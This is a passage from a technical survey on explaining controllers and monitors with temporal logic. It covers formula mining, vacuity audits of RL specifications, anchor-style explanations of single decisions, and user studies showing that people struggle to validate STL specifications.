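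The software identified all 36 target formulas, from up to 5.1 million candidates, when it compared all rival formulas. It started with ten labelled traces and needed 6.2 more on average, or 2.5 when the traces had to be feasible in a particular environment. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. However, a program took the user's place and labelled every trace correctly. A person who mislabelled one trace could permanently eliminate the intended formula.

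Roy and Huang use LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. Like LTL, it has no thresholds or times in seconds, so there are finitely many formulas of a given size. An STL version of their method would need to restrict thresholds and time bounds to a grid to keep the number of formulas finite. STL Debugger can already construct a trace that satisfies one of two STL formulas but not the other.

The person's labels describe what that person wants, which may differ from what a controller does. To choose between two formulas that summarise a controller, engineers could instead search for a starting state from which the controller's trace violates one formula and satisfies the other. This search is a falsification problem, and any trace it finds shows that the violated formula does not hold for every run.

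### Comparing good strategies with bad ones

In an environment with random events, even a good controller may do the right thing in only nine runs out of ten, and a formula that has to hold on every trace can't describe that. Roy and colleagues therefore infer formulas about probabilities. They also compare trained strategies with one another instead of with random motion. In their example, an agent delivers coffee in an office where part of the floor is slippery:

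`P≥0.9[ F( coffee ∧ F office ) ] ∧ P≥0.9[ G ¬decoration ]`

With probability at least 0.9, the agent gets coffee and then reaches the office, and with probability at least 0.9, it never runs into the decoration.

The software enumerates LTL formulas to go inside the brackets. For each formula, a model checker (a program that computes probabilities from a model) calculates the probability that each strategy satisfies it. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.92 for the good strategies and 0.60 and 0.30 for the bad ones, any threshold above 0.60 and up to 0.92 separates them. If no single formula works, the software combines several with "and" and "or".

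This gives a more informative contrast than a random walk, but the result depends on the choice of bad strategies. Roy and colleagues note that more than one smallest formula may exist. The model checker also needs a finite model of each strategy in its environment. For a neural network driving a real car, engineers would have to estimate the model's probabilities from test runs.

### Clauses that are true but irrelevant

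A formula can be true of every run and still contain a clause that played no part in the behaviour. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) proposes an audit for such clauses, also in LTLf. The audit applies to formulas that people wrote to guide or evaluate training, but mined formulas can have the same problem.

The main example is FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The formula is

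`F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G( act → F reset )`

The last clause means that if the agent enters an activation square, it must later visit a reset square. Two paths reach the goal safely in eight moves. One crosses the activation square and then the reset square. The other avoids the activation square, so the last clause is vacuously true. Both paths earn the same reward and satisfy the formula with probability 1.

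To tell them apart, the audit replaces "reset" with something impossible. The last clause then becomes `G ¬act`. The path that avoids the activation square still satisfies the changed formula, so the reset did no work there. The other path now violates it, so the reset was needed. The vacuity score of a policy is

`V = 1 − P( the reset was needed, given that the run satisfied the formula )`

It is 1 for the path that avoids the activation square and 0 for the other. If 90 of 100 runs satisfy the formula and 30 of those needed the reset, V is 2/3.

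A high score may result from the environment rather than the controller, so the audit also computes the lowest score that any policy could achieve while satisfying the formula about as often. If that lowest score is also 1, the clause could not have made a difference. The audit also compares the controller with other trained policies whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of its own and whose reward differs from its own by at most 5% of the possible range.

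Bacchiani trained policies with three kinds of reward: for the task alone, for satisfying the formula by the end, and a variant of the second that also rewards progress along the way. The audit covers nine small environments and 173 published formulas, and sorts the outcomes into six groups:

| Outcome | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies differ in whether they use the clause, and the kind of reward affects which | FrozenLake |
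| Invariance | The clause plays the same role under every kind of reward | A taxi that must revisit a maintenance point after a warning |
| Attenuation | The clause is sometimes irrelevant, but the kind of reward doesn't predict when | Delivering coffee and mail in an office |
| Trade-off | The policy with the highest reward isn't the one that satisfies the formula most often | Controlling the level in a water tank |
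| Learnability split | A satisfying policy exists, but some kinds of reward fail to find it or need far more training | Visiting coloured squares while avoiding a moving enemy |
| Invalid ablation | Weakening the clause doesn't give a valid experiment | Some of the 173 published formulas |

Bacchiani proves that removing a clause from the formula, retraining and checking whether the policy changes can give misleading results. A policy that always satisfies the full formula also always satisfies the formula without the clause, so it is optimal under both rewards. In FrozenLake, both eight-move paths are optimal with or without the reset clause, so if the two training runs end on different paths, the difference may be due to chance. However, an experiment with two independent objectives did detect that the formula influenced training.

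The replacement test applies directly to STL. In the recovery rule, replacing "gap ≥ 10" with false leaves `G[0,3] ¬( gap < 5 )`, the same formula that Dokhanchi and colleagues' vacuity check uses. The original gap trace violates this formula, so the recovery mattered on that trace. Engineers can therefore estimate V from recorded runs of any black-box controller.

The floor is harder to transfer. Bacchiani can compute it exactly because every environment has finitely many states and actions, and the policies are tables of values, not neural networks. The proof about retraining applies only when the reward depends solely on whether a run satisfies the formula. If the reward is robustness, it also depends on the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the formula, so the full and weakened formulas can have different best policies.

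The replacement test is useful for mined formulas too. TLNet's constraint for Capture is "blue at the red flag, or red not at the blue flag". In a run where red never reaches the blue flag, the first half doesn't affect whether the constraint holds. Yuasa and colleagues explain that TLNet includes it because the weights of the task and the constraint are fixed at 0.5 each, so TLNet can give the task more importance only by repeating it inside the constraint. Someone who didn't know this could reasonably conclude that the blue robot tolerates red at the blue flag whenever blue has reached the red flag.

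## Explaining a single decision of a controller or monitor

To explain a single decision, such as why a car braked at a particular moment or why an alarm sounded at 3 a.m., software takes the recorded input signal and the output that followed, then looks for a short property of the signal that makes the same output very likely. This task is narrower than summarising a whole policy in a formula, which doesn't explain why a particular decision was made.

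In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors, a general method for explaining a single decision. Chiu, Le Ny and David adapted it to signals and STL in *Temporal Logic Explanations for Dynamic Decision Systems* (2023). Chiu's master's thesis, *Explainability and reliability for automated dynamic decision systems* (2022), on which the article is based, gives the details of the search and the experiments.

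### Precision and coverage

The software makes many altered copies of the recorded signal and runs the controller on each. The random procedure that alters the signal is the perturbation distribution. Two probabilities then describe any property of the signal:

`precision = P( same output as the recorded one, given that the property holds )`

`coverage = P( the property holds )`

A property of the recorded signal is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, such as 99%. Among several anchors, the method selects the one with the highest coverage.

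Chiu illustrates this with a thermostat that switches off if either of the last two readings was above 20 °C. The recorded readings are 19 and 21, so the thermostat is off. Suppose we draw each reading in the altered copies independently from 17, 19 and 21, which gives nine equally likely pairs. "The second reading is above 20" holds for three pairs, and the thermostat is off for all three, so the precision is 100% and the coverage is 33%. "At least one reading is above 20" holds for five pairs, and the thermostat is off for all five, so the precision is again 100% but the coverage is 56%. The two properties have equal precision, but the second has higher coverage and is the rule the thermostat actually follows.

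### Building the formula

The search grows a formula one clause at a time:

1. List the possible clauses. Each says that one signal is above or below a threshold, "always" or "eventually" within some time interval. Thresholds come from a grid, and only clauses that are true of the recorded signal stay on the list.
2. Start with the formula "true", which every signal satisfies.
3. Consider adding each clause with "and", and estimate the precision of the results by simulating batches of altered signals, typically 256 at a time.
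4. Add the best clause. If the precision is still too low, go back to step 3.
5. Once the precision is high enough, loosen the formula for as long as the precision stays above the threshold.

With thousands of clauses to combine, the software can't test every formula. Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from the Go program AlphaGo, decides which ones get the next batch. In its basic form, it picks the formula with the highest value of

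`estimated precision + √( 2 · ln N / n )`

where n is the number of samples that satisfied this formula and N the number that satisfied the shorter formula it grew from. Suppose N is 1,000. A formula with 95% precision on 500 samples scores 0.95 + 0.17 = 1.12, and one with 90% on 50 samples scores 0.90 + 0.53 = 1.43. The less-tested formula gets the next batch. When the time comes to add a clause for good, the software subtracts the square root instead, and the well-tested formula wins by 0.78 to 0.37.

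The search also looks several clauses ahead. Any signal that satisfies a long formula also satisfies every shorter formula that was extended to produce it, so one simulation improves the estimates for all of these formulas.

Chiu reports no coverage figures for the formulas found. The software discards a formula if no signal in a batch of 256 satisfies it, so it would rarely discard one with a coverage of at least 3%. Chiu argues that the formulas it keeps therefore almost certainly have at least that coverage. This doesn't follow, because the software would also keep 92% of formulas with a coverage of 1%.

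### A monitor whose answer is known

Chiu first tested the method on alarms with known causes. The black box monitored one of five requirements on the simulated automatic transmission also used as a falsification benchmark. Each requirement was an STL formula, so the correct explanation for an alarm was the negation of that formula.

| Explanation found for the alarm | Clauses on the list | Time |
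|---|---|---|
| `F[0,10] (rpm > 4750)` | 7,680 | 36 min |
| `F[0,20] (speed > 120)` | 4,851 | 22 min |
| `G[2,30] (rpm < 3000) ∧ F[0,4] (speed > 35)` | 4,096 | 2 h 20 min |
| `G[0,30] (rpm < 3000) ∧ F[0,8] (speed > 50)` | 4,096 | 3 h 1 min |
| `G[0,30] (rpm < 3000) ∧ F[0,20] (speed > 65)` | 4,096 | 6 h 57 min |

All five have an estimated precision of 100%, and four are exactly right. The third should begin at 0 seconds instead of 2, which makes almost no difference because the engine is unlikely to pass 3,000 revolutions per minute that early.

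The loosening step was essential. Before it, the third formula required the speed to stay above 35 from second 4 to second 26. That version also had a precision of 100%, but it would have misled an engineer about what set off the alarm.

The grids happened to contain every correct threshold, which may not be true in a real case. The results therefore don't show what the search returns when the correct threshold falls between two grid values.

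### A gear change and a turn command

In the next experiment, the simulated car was in fourth gear when the driver floored the accelerator to overtake, and the transmission shifted down to third. The search looked at the four seconds before the shift and found

`F[−1,−1] (throttle > 0.9) ∧ G[−4,−2] (speed > 45) ∧ F[−4,−1] (speed < 70)`

The formula means that the throttle was more than 90% open one second before the decision, the speed was above 45 miles per hour from four to two seconds before it, and the speed was below 70 miles per hour at some point in the last four seconds. The precision was 91.18% for the throttle clause alone and 99.41% for the whole formula, after about an hour of computing.

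The result closely matches the transmission's shift schedule, which was not available to the search. According to Chiu, the car would have stayed in fourth gear above 70 miles per hour and dropped straight to second below 45.

The only neural network in the experiments was ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks, each with six hidden layers and 300 neurons. In a simulated encounter, it advised a strong right turn for ten seconds and then switched to a weak one. The explanation was

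`F[−4,−2] (angle > 1.57) ∧ F[−4,−1] (distance > 3500)`

At some moment between four and two seconds earlier, the other aircraft was behind the drone on its left (1.57 radians is 90 degrees), and at some moment in the last four seconds it was more than 3,500 metres away. The estimated precision was 100%, and the search took about four hours on a desktop processor. A person could easily conclude that the network relaxed the turn because the danger had passed, and that may be right.

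But the network can't have used those facts directly, because it has no record of where the other aircraft was four seconds ago. At each step it receives only the current distance, angles and speeds, the time until the aircraft are at the same height, and the previous advice. The formula predicts the advice because the aircraft move smoothly, so their earlier positions largely determine their present ones. The formula therefore describes a regularity of the closed loop, which includes the flight paths as well as the network.

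### The perturbation distribution is part of the explanation

Suppose a cruise controller brakes whenever the gap is below 10 metres and the speed is above 20 metres per second. It has just braked at a gap of 8 and a speed of 30. If the altered copies draw both values independently and evenly from a range, the best anchor depends on the ranges:

| Range of gaps | Range of speeds | Anchor with 100% precision and the highest coverage | Coverage |
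|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 25 to 35 | gap < 10 | 50% |
| 7 to 9 | 0 to 40 | speed > 20 | 50% |
| 0 to 20 | 0 to 40 | gap < 10 ∧ speed > 20 | 25% |
| 7 to 9 | 25 to 35 | true | 100% |

Every row uses the same controller and decision. In the last row, the controller brakes for every altered copy, so the formula that requires nothing is the best anchor. With very wide ranges, the recorded output may instead become too rare to sample.

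Chiu acknowledges both problems and leaves the choice of distribution to the user. In the transmission experiments, the throttle varied between 0 and 100% for the engine-speed alarm but only between 70 and 100% for the 120 speed limit. The narrower range probably made violations common enough to study, since random sampling found no violations of that limit in the falsification competition. An anchor is therefore incomplete without its perturbation distribution, just as a violation rate is incomplete without its test conditions.

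### Other ways to explain one decision

Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) later addressed the same question with a different method in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*. They score how much each reading contributed to a prediction, using LIME or SHAP, and turn the scores into rules such as "the value at step 12 lies between 0.3 and 0.8". They compared the results with ordinary anchors, which don't use STL, on 43 datasets. Within their time budget, they could process 25 datasets with anchors, 28 with LIME and 27 with SHAP, so the scoring methods had only a small advantage in speed. Anchors used the fewest readings per rule.

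Mozolewski and colleagues also point out that several rules can be equally valid for one prediction, because neighbouring readings tend to rise and fall together. They merge these into a single rule, so a person has less to read but can't see that there were others.

*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a tool that looks for small changes to the inputs that would have prevented a failure. DeCaF learns from simulated passes and failures, proposes changed inputs and replays them in the simulator to confirm that the system passes. It then infers a general condition for passing. For a cruise controller that let the gap to the car ahead fall below 50 metres, the condition was that the car ahead brakes no harder than 0.5 m/s² in the first 5 seconds.

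DeCaF's changes are supposed to be minimal, but its main example includes unnecessary ones. In that example, an engine fails its requirement by exceeding 4,750 revolutions per minute within 10 seconds. DeCaF's condition for passing has three parts: a throttle limit for the first 7 seconds, a minimum braking level from second 17, and another throttle limit from second 36. Only the first part can affect the engine's speed during the first 10 seconds.

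*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) gives an exact counterpart of anchors for systems with a finite model. It defines a sufficient reason as a set of input events that guarantees the same outcome whatever the other inputs are. In the paper's example, a faulty scheduler never serves user 2 once user 1 has made a request. In a recording where both users make requests at every step, the single event "user 1 makes a request at time 0" is enough to explain why user 2 is never served. A model checker establishes this for all possible inputs, so the method does not need a perturbation distribution. However, it uses LTL instead of STL and requires a complete model of the system.

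### Replacing the monitor with a readable one

All of these methods leave the original system in place. The alternative is to build a classifier that works with STL formulas from the start.

*Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) presents STELLE, a classifier that starts with a large set of randomly generated STL formulas, called concepts. For a new recording, it measures how well each concept fits and how unusual that fit would be for the other classes. A small neural network turns these scores into a predicted class. To explain the prediction, STELLE identifies the concepts that contributed most, adjusts their thresholds, simplifies them and joins them with "and". The result is a formula such as `F[30,40] (x₁ ≥ 2.156)`. Joining the explanations of single recordings with "or" gives a formula for the whole class.

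STELLE averaged 64% accuracy on ten public datasets of movement, heart, brain and chemical recordings. Ferfoglia and colleagues describe this as competitive, but one of the conventional methods in their comparison averaged 79%. They examined STELLE's explanations on three of the datasets, using settings that put accuracy ahead of readability.

| Dataset | STELLE's accuracy | Average size, one correct prediction | Average size, whole class | Share of a class that satisfies its formula |
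|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 96% | 9.1 | 30.2 | 50.0% |
| ERing | 84% | 3.8 | 8.7 | 66.7% |
| Epilepsy | 94% | 9.2 | 101.8 | 74.6% |

The explanations of single predictions are short enough to read, but a formula with 102 parts is too long and still misses a quarter of the class. One published class formula for ERing has the form "A, or A and B, or C", in which "A and B" is redundant.

Every explanation of a single prediction was true of its own recording and false of all training recordings from other classes, even when STELLE predicted the wrong class. The score measures whether a formula separates labelled recordings, so a high score is not strong evidence that the formula reflects how the network reached its prediction.

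*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the extra network and classifies with the formulas. Each class has one formula, which its members should satisfy and all other recordings should violate. For each class, the classifier adds up the absolute values of the robustness scores that have the wrong sign for that class, then picks the class with the smallest total. Suppose a recording has robustness −0.1 for formula A and −0.4 for formula B. Class A has a total of 0.1 and class B a total of 0.4, so the classifier picks A, even though the recording violates formula A.

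Wang and colleagues therefore report how often the formulas are true as well as how often the label is right:

| Data | Classes | Recordings | Correct label | Own formula true | Own formula true and all others false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships near a harbour | 3 | 2,000 | 96.0% | 87.3% | 79.7% |
| Synthetic paths | 7 | 17,500 | 99.5% | 94.4% | 69.5% |
| Robot arm tasks (CALVIN) | 12 | 3,620 | 89.5% | 70.8% | 56.8% |

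The formulas are short, with one to seven comparisons each for the robot arm. However, the formula for the arm's "rotate" task requires the arm to reach a height that it never reaches. No test recording satisfies this formula, yet the classifier labels 71% of the recordings correctly. An engineer who used the formula to explain a correct label would misdescribe what the arm did.

To express uncertainty, Wang and colleagues use conformal prediction, the method that monitors use to put a margin around forecast robustness. Here it produces a list of possible classes instead of a single label. If the same margin is used for all classes, the list can contain the true class 90% of the time overall but much less often for a difficult class. On the synthetic data, one class was on the list for only 46.0% of its recordings. A separate margin for each class raised that rate to 87.2%. For the robot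 arm, separate margins raised the lowest rate for any class from 75.0% to 87.0%, and the average list grew from 1.13 to 1.25 classes. The guarantee applies only to the label, so the list can include the true class even when that class's formula is false.

A readable replacement can be at least as accurate as the original. In the artificial pancreas experiments, twelve rules with fitted thresholds outperformed a recurrent network. But a replacement explains only its own decisions. Even if a new monitor agrees with a hospital's existing one 95% of the time, its rules may not explain a particular alarm from the existing monitor, because the new one might have raised that alarm for a different reason or not raised it at all.

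### How far a local rule reaches

An anchor supports only the claim that the output is nearly always the same when the formula holds and signals vary around the recorded one in a stated way. In the gear change example, the transmission does something else in about one in 170 of the runs where the formula holds. Those exceptions may be the dangerous cases, and the precision figure doesn't describe them.

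The formula may be wrong outside the sampled range. In every ACAS Xu sample, the drone flew at 300 metres per second and the other aircraft at 100, so an engineer can't assume that the threshold of 3,500 metres applies when the other aircraft flies faster.

High precision also doesn't show that an anchor caused the decision. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe use a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. "Billy throws" is a sufficient reason, because his rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's hadn't, but it isn't the cause. Similarly, if a controller brakes whenever the gap is small or the light is red, and both conditions hold, the anchor "the light is red" may have a precision of 100% even if the controller responded to the gap.

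Engineers can test an anchor further with the methods from earlier sections. A falsification search can look for a run in which the formula holds but the output differs, including outside the original range. If the formula refers only to a network's current inputs, verification software can check it for every input in a region. ACAS Xu is a standard benchmark for such checks, which pair a condition on the inputs with a condition on the output. The published anchor doesn't fit that form because it refers to earlier positions. To prove it, the software would also need equations for how both aircraft move.

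## Whether people can use the formulas to judge a system

Researchers often present formulas as something people can understand, as Zhou and colleagues do with the rules of their pancreas monitor. They usually reason that because every symbol has a defined meaning, a person who knows the meanings can read a formula and tell what the system will do. Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory have tested whether people can use formulas to judge a system correctly.

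### Claims that nobody had tested

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, first checked the evidence for the claim that people can interpret formal specifications. They searched a research database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 papers they found, 25 made the claim, and none of the 25 had tested it on anyone except their own authors. Three cited social-science research in support of their approach but did not build it into their method.

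One search of one database will miss some papers. But if these 25 papers are typical, finding none that tested whether people can use the formulas rules out a testing rate of about 11% or more, by the same calculation as for test runs without a violation.

Siu and colleagues infer that researchers call a formula interpretable when most of its numbers refer to something meaningful and it isn't too long, though nobody states how long is too long. They give an example that earlier researchers had mined from data. Written out in full, it is

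`( G[470,491] (z < 1.69) ∧ G[473,490] (v_y ≥ 3.31) ) ∨ ( ¬G[470,491] (z < 1.69) ∧ F[473,491] (y < 10.54) )`

Each part is easy to read aloud. It is much harder to tell what kind of movement the whole formula describes.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues then asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a simple game. Most were volunteers from the general public, and some came from formal-methods research groups. Participants rated their own familiarity with formal methods, and the researchers lowered a rating if the person's explanation showed a misunderstanding, such as treating everyday arithmetic as formal logic. After this correction, 13 people counted as familiar with formal methods.

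In the game, a blue team on a grid has to reach a flag and bring it home without being caught by red agents, which never move. Each case showed a map and an STL specification that limited the plans blue could follow. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

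The study tested validation in the strict sense. Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and rated their confidence in each answer. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Before the test, everyone received an introduction to the game and the notation, with practice questions and feedback. Participants earned extra money for correct answers.

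The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among three answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would give 50% on average, and the typical participant did no better than that.

| Factor | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Formula, text or tree | No significant effect |
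| Length (17 to 49 symbols) and nesting (2 to 4 levels) | No significant effect |
| Age | No significant effect |
| Education | Significant in the main analysis, but not in a follow-up test |
| Familiarity with formal methods | Higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.28 |
| Whether the specification was valid | Large effect |

Participants preferred the English text to the other formats but weren't significantly more accurate with it. The text replaced every symbol with words, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Shorter formulas didn't help significantly either, although TLNet's machine-computed metrics give them better scores. Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on complex specifications. They note that all the specifications they tested were simple compared with what most mobile robots need, so the effect could be stronger with more complex ones.

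Expertise helped only a little. Familiarity had a correlation of 0.28 with people's ranks, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in them. The 13 familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were only slightly more confident when they were right. An engineer couldn't have used either group's confidence to decide which answers to double-check.

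### A specification that allows a losing path

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people look for a winning plan and stop once they find one.

A small made-up example shows how that happens. A grid has five columns (x from 0 to 4) and three rows (y from 0 to 2). The blue robot starts at (0, 1), the flag is at (4, 1), and a red robot stands still at (2, 0). Each second, blue moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Blue wins if it reaches the flag within 10 seconds without ever coming within one square of red, counting diagonals. The specification is

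`F[0,10] ( flag < 1 ) ∧ G[0,6] ( red > 1 )`

where "flag" and "red" are blue's distances from the flag and from the red robot, and a diagonal step counts as one square. Two of the paths that satisfy it are:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A, position | 0,1 | 0,2 | 1,2 | 2,2 | 3,2 | 4,2 | 4,1 | 4,1 | 4,1 | 4,1 | 4,1 |
| Path A, distance from red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
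| Path B, position | 0,1 | 0,1 | 0,1 | 0,1 | 0,1 | 0,1 | 0,1 | 1,1 | 2,1 | 3,1 | 4,1 |
| Path B, distance from red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The specification is invalid because both paths satisfy it, but blue wins only on path A. On path A, blue goes around red and reaches the flag at 6 seconds. A person who imagines a sensible robot will probably think of this path, so the specification will seem valid. On path B, blue waits for 6 seconds, until the rule about red expires, then walks straight past red and reaches the flag at 10 seconds, but it has already lost at 7 seconds. Changing G[0,6] to G[0,10] repairs the specification.

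Path A shows only that the specification allows a win. The specification is valid only if every permitted path wins, so a single losing path makes it invalid, however many winning paths a reviewer finds. The bias is therefore dangerous in safety work, where the reviewer needs to notice losing paths such as path B.

Siu and colleagues cite older experiments by Vinter and others that found similar biases with Z, a formal language for specifying software. Trained computer scientists often applied the habits of everyday language instead of the rules of logic, especially when a specification referred to real-world things. Years of experience predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

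### Asking people to build examples

If people stop at the first winning plan, asking them to construct paths themselves might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, using a similar game with 55 participants. A blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps and stay more than one space away from motionless red players. Each participant judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid.

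The control group only had to answer, while the other two groups first had to draw example paths on the map. They had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a monitor checked each path against the specification and rejected any that violated it. The table leaves out four people who thought aloud while taking the test, whom the researchers analysed separately.

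| Group | Participants | Gave up | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Example paths, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Example paths, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups were more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences in accuracy between them were not significant. Drawing paths doubled the time people spent. These accuracy and time figures exclude people who gave up.

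The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain, though. With about 15 people per group and this much variation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the feedback group and the controls runs from about −6 to +16 percentage points. The scoring also worked slightly against the feedback group. After three rejected paths, its members could give up on a question and guess, and the researchers counted every such guess as wrong. This happened on 8 of 160 questions.

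In the group without feedback, 34% of participants' paths violated the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some missed a time limit by one step, and others left whole parts of the formula unsatisfied. In the group with feedback, the monitor rejected 108 of 506 paths, or 21%. Many participants therefore had trouble with the meaning of the formula even for a single path they chose themselves.

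Drawing correct paths didn't guarantee a correct judgement either. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers came with correctly drawn paths more often than right answers did. Participants who drew three winning paths that satisfied the specification, all like path A, could wrongly conclude that it was valid. The opposite was true for valid specifications, partly because every permitted path wins, so anyone who answers "invalid" can only support that answer with a path that breaks the specification.

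One participant found a better strategy. They imagined the robot as "suicidal" and trying to get caught, and if it couldn't get caught, they checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. This is manual falsification, and it leads quickly to path B. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases. They also propose testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who do this kind of work professionally.

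The affirmation bias did not clearly reappear in this experiment, since accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the specification was valid. Drawing paths or having only two answers to choose from may have weakened the bias, or the sample may have been too small to detect it.

### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

Overall accuracy was 45% in the first experiment and 65% in the second, but this doesn't show that people improved, because guessing gives 33% with the first experiment's three answers and 50% with the second's two. If we rescale both scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, they become 0.18 and 0.30. This comparison assumes that people who don't know the answer pick each option equally often, which doesn't fit the bias towards "valid".

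Merging the two kinds of "invalid" in the first experiment would be fairer. A participant who knew that a specification was invalid but picked the wrong reason would then count as correct, so accuracy would be at least 45%. The published averages don't show how much higher it would be.

The second experiment also used longer specifications, with 43 to 97 symbols, and a simpler game in which blue didn't have to carry a flag home. It excluded people who gave up. Comparisons within each experiment are therefore safer than comparisons between them. No format or exercise clearly improved accuracy in either experiment.

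### Judging one trace, reading a formula and writing one

Other studies examine separately the skills that validation combines. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied LTL, the older logic for computer programs. Two of them had attended a talk about LTL in robot planning where the speaker made a mistake in the introduction. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed it.

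They gave people three kinds of question, which asked them to decide whether a trace satisfied a formula, translate a formula into English, or write a formula that matched an English sentence. A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, used similar questions with new groups, some of which worked with LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

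| Group | Judge one trace | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, written survey (57) | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who knew LTL (29) | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, thinking aloud (11) | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2023 (22) | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2024 (18) | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of an LTLf symposium and colleagues (24) | 8% | 20% | 34% |
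| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL (31) | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Embedded-systems students, after the lecture (24) | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The first three rows come from the 2022 study, and their figures for single traces count the errors that the researchers could classify. In every row, people are best at judging one trace and worst at writing a formula, the step that all testing, proof and monitoring depend on.

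Even students who had only read a textbook chapter judged 73% of single traces correctly. Participants in both Lincoln Laboratory experiments did worse when judging whether every trace a formula permits is acceptable. The studies differed in their participants, logics and numbers of answers, so we can't tell from them how much harder the second task is. It must be at least as hard, though, because it requires understanding what the formula requires of a single trace and also searching through all the others.

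Many of the errors form patterns that would also matter in STL:

- About half of the students in the written survey, and nine of the eleven who thought aloud, misread "until". They believed that "x until y" could be true even if y never happens. A person with this belief would misread the rule about the door and the key.
- People often left out "always". For "whenever the engine is on, the headlight comes on then or later", they might write a formula that constrains only the first moment.
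- Asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on exactly once, some wrote `F( red ∧ X G ¬red )`, where X means "at the next step". This requires a last flash of red but allows any number of earlier ones. A correct version is `¬red U ( red ∧ X G ¬red )`.

Experts also made the last mistake, including two formal-methods researchers in the 2022 study and several respondents in the symposium group. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. They also warn that software may not reveal such errors. If an engineer misunderstands the requirement in the same way when building the system and writing the formula, the system will pass the check.

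The finite-trace version caused mistakes of its own. The formula `G( red → X( ¬red ∧ X red ) )` requires every red light to go off at the next step and come on again at the step after. Several people described these steps correctly and added that the trace needs at least three states. But no finite trace with a red light can satisfy the formula, because each red light requires another red light two steps later. As on path B, people understood the parts of the formula but missed something that follows from them together.

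Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 trace data and found signs of the bias they had seen in their own experiment. Participants had more trouble with traces that violated the formula than with traces that satisfied it. The students who thought aloud did not give significantly more correct answers than wrong ones on the violating traces.

### How far these results reach

Defenders of formal specifications can object that most participants in the Lincoln Laboratory experiments were novices, whereas a company would probably give the job to trained staff. The first experiment found only a small advantage for people who knew formal methods, but Siu and colleagues concede that such people rarely practise checking specifications by hand. The second had only seven participants who rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5. Neither experiment tested engineers who had worked for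 years with the system they were judging, and the research on Z suggests that long experience matters.

Each participant also took part in only one session. Hurley and colleagues point out that teaching methods like theirs usually show strong effects over a semester or more.

Both games took place on a grid with opponents that never moved. Real roads are more complicated, which probably makes judgement harder, but drivers know far more about roads than about an invented game. The games also had exact rules for winning, which Hurley and colleagues used so that every question had a correct answer. They treat winning as a stand-in for intentions that are harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". If engineers can write their intention as a formula, software such as STL Debugger can compare it with the specification, and nobody needs to judge the specification by eye.

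The most serious objection is to the definition of interpretability, which requires a person to validate a specification by foreseeing everything it permits. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that this is a particularly high demand. A formula could fail this test and still help an engineer understand a recorded violation, notice a wrong threshold or discuss a requirement with a colleague, but neither experiment measured those uses. The definition is still the right one for anyone who wants to approve a controller because its specification looks safe.

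### Aids and training

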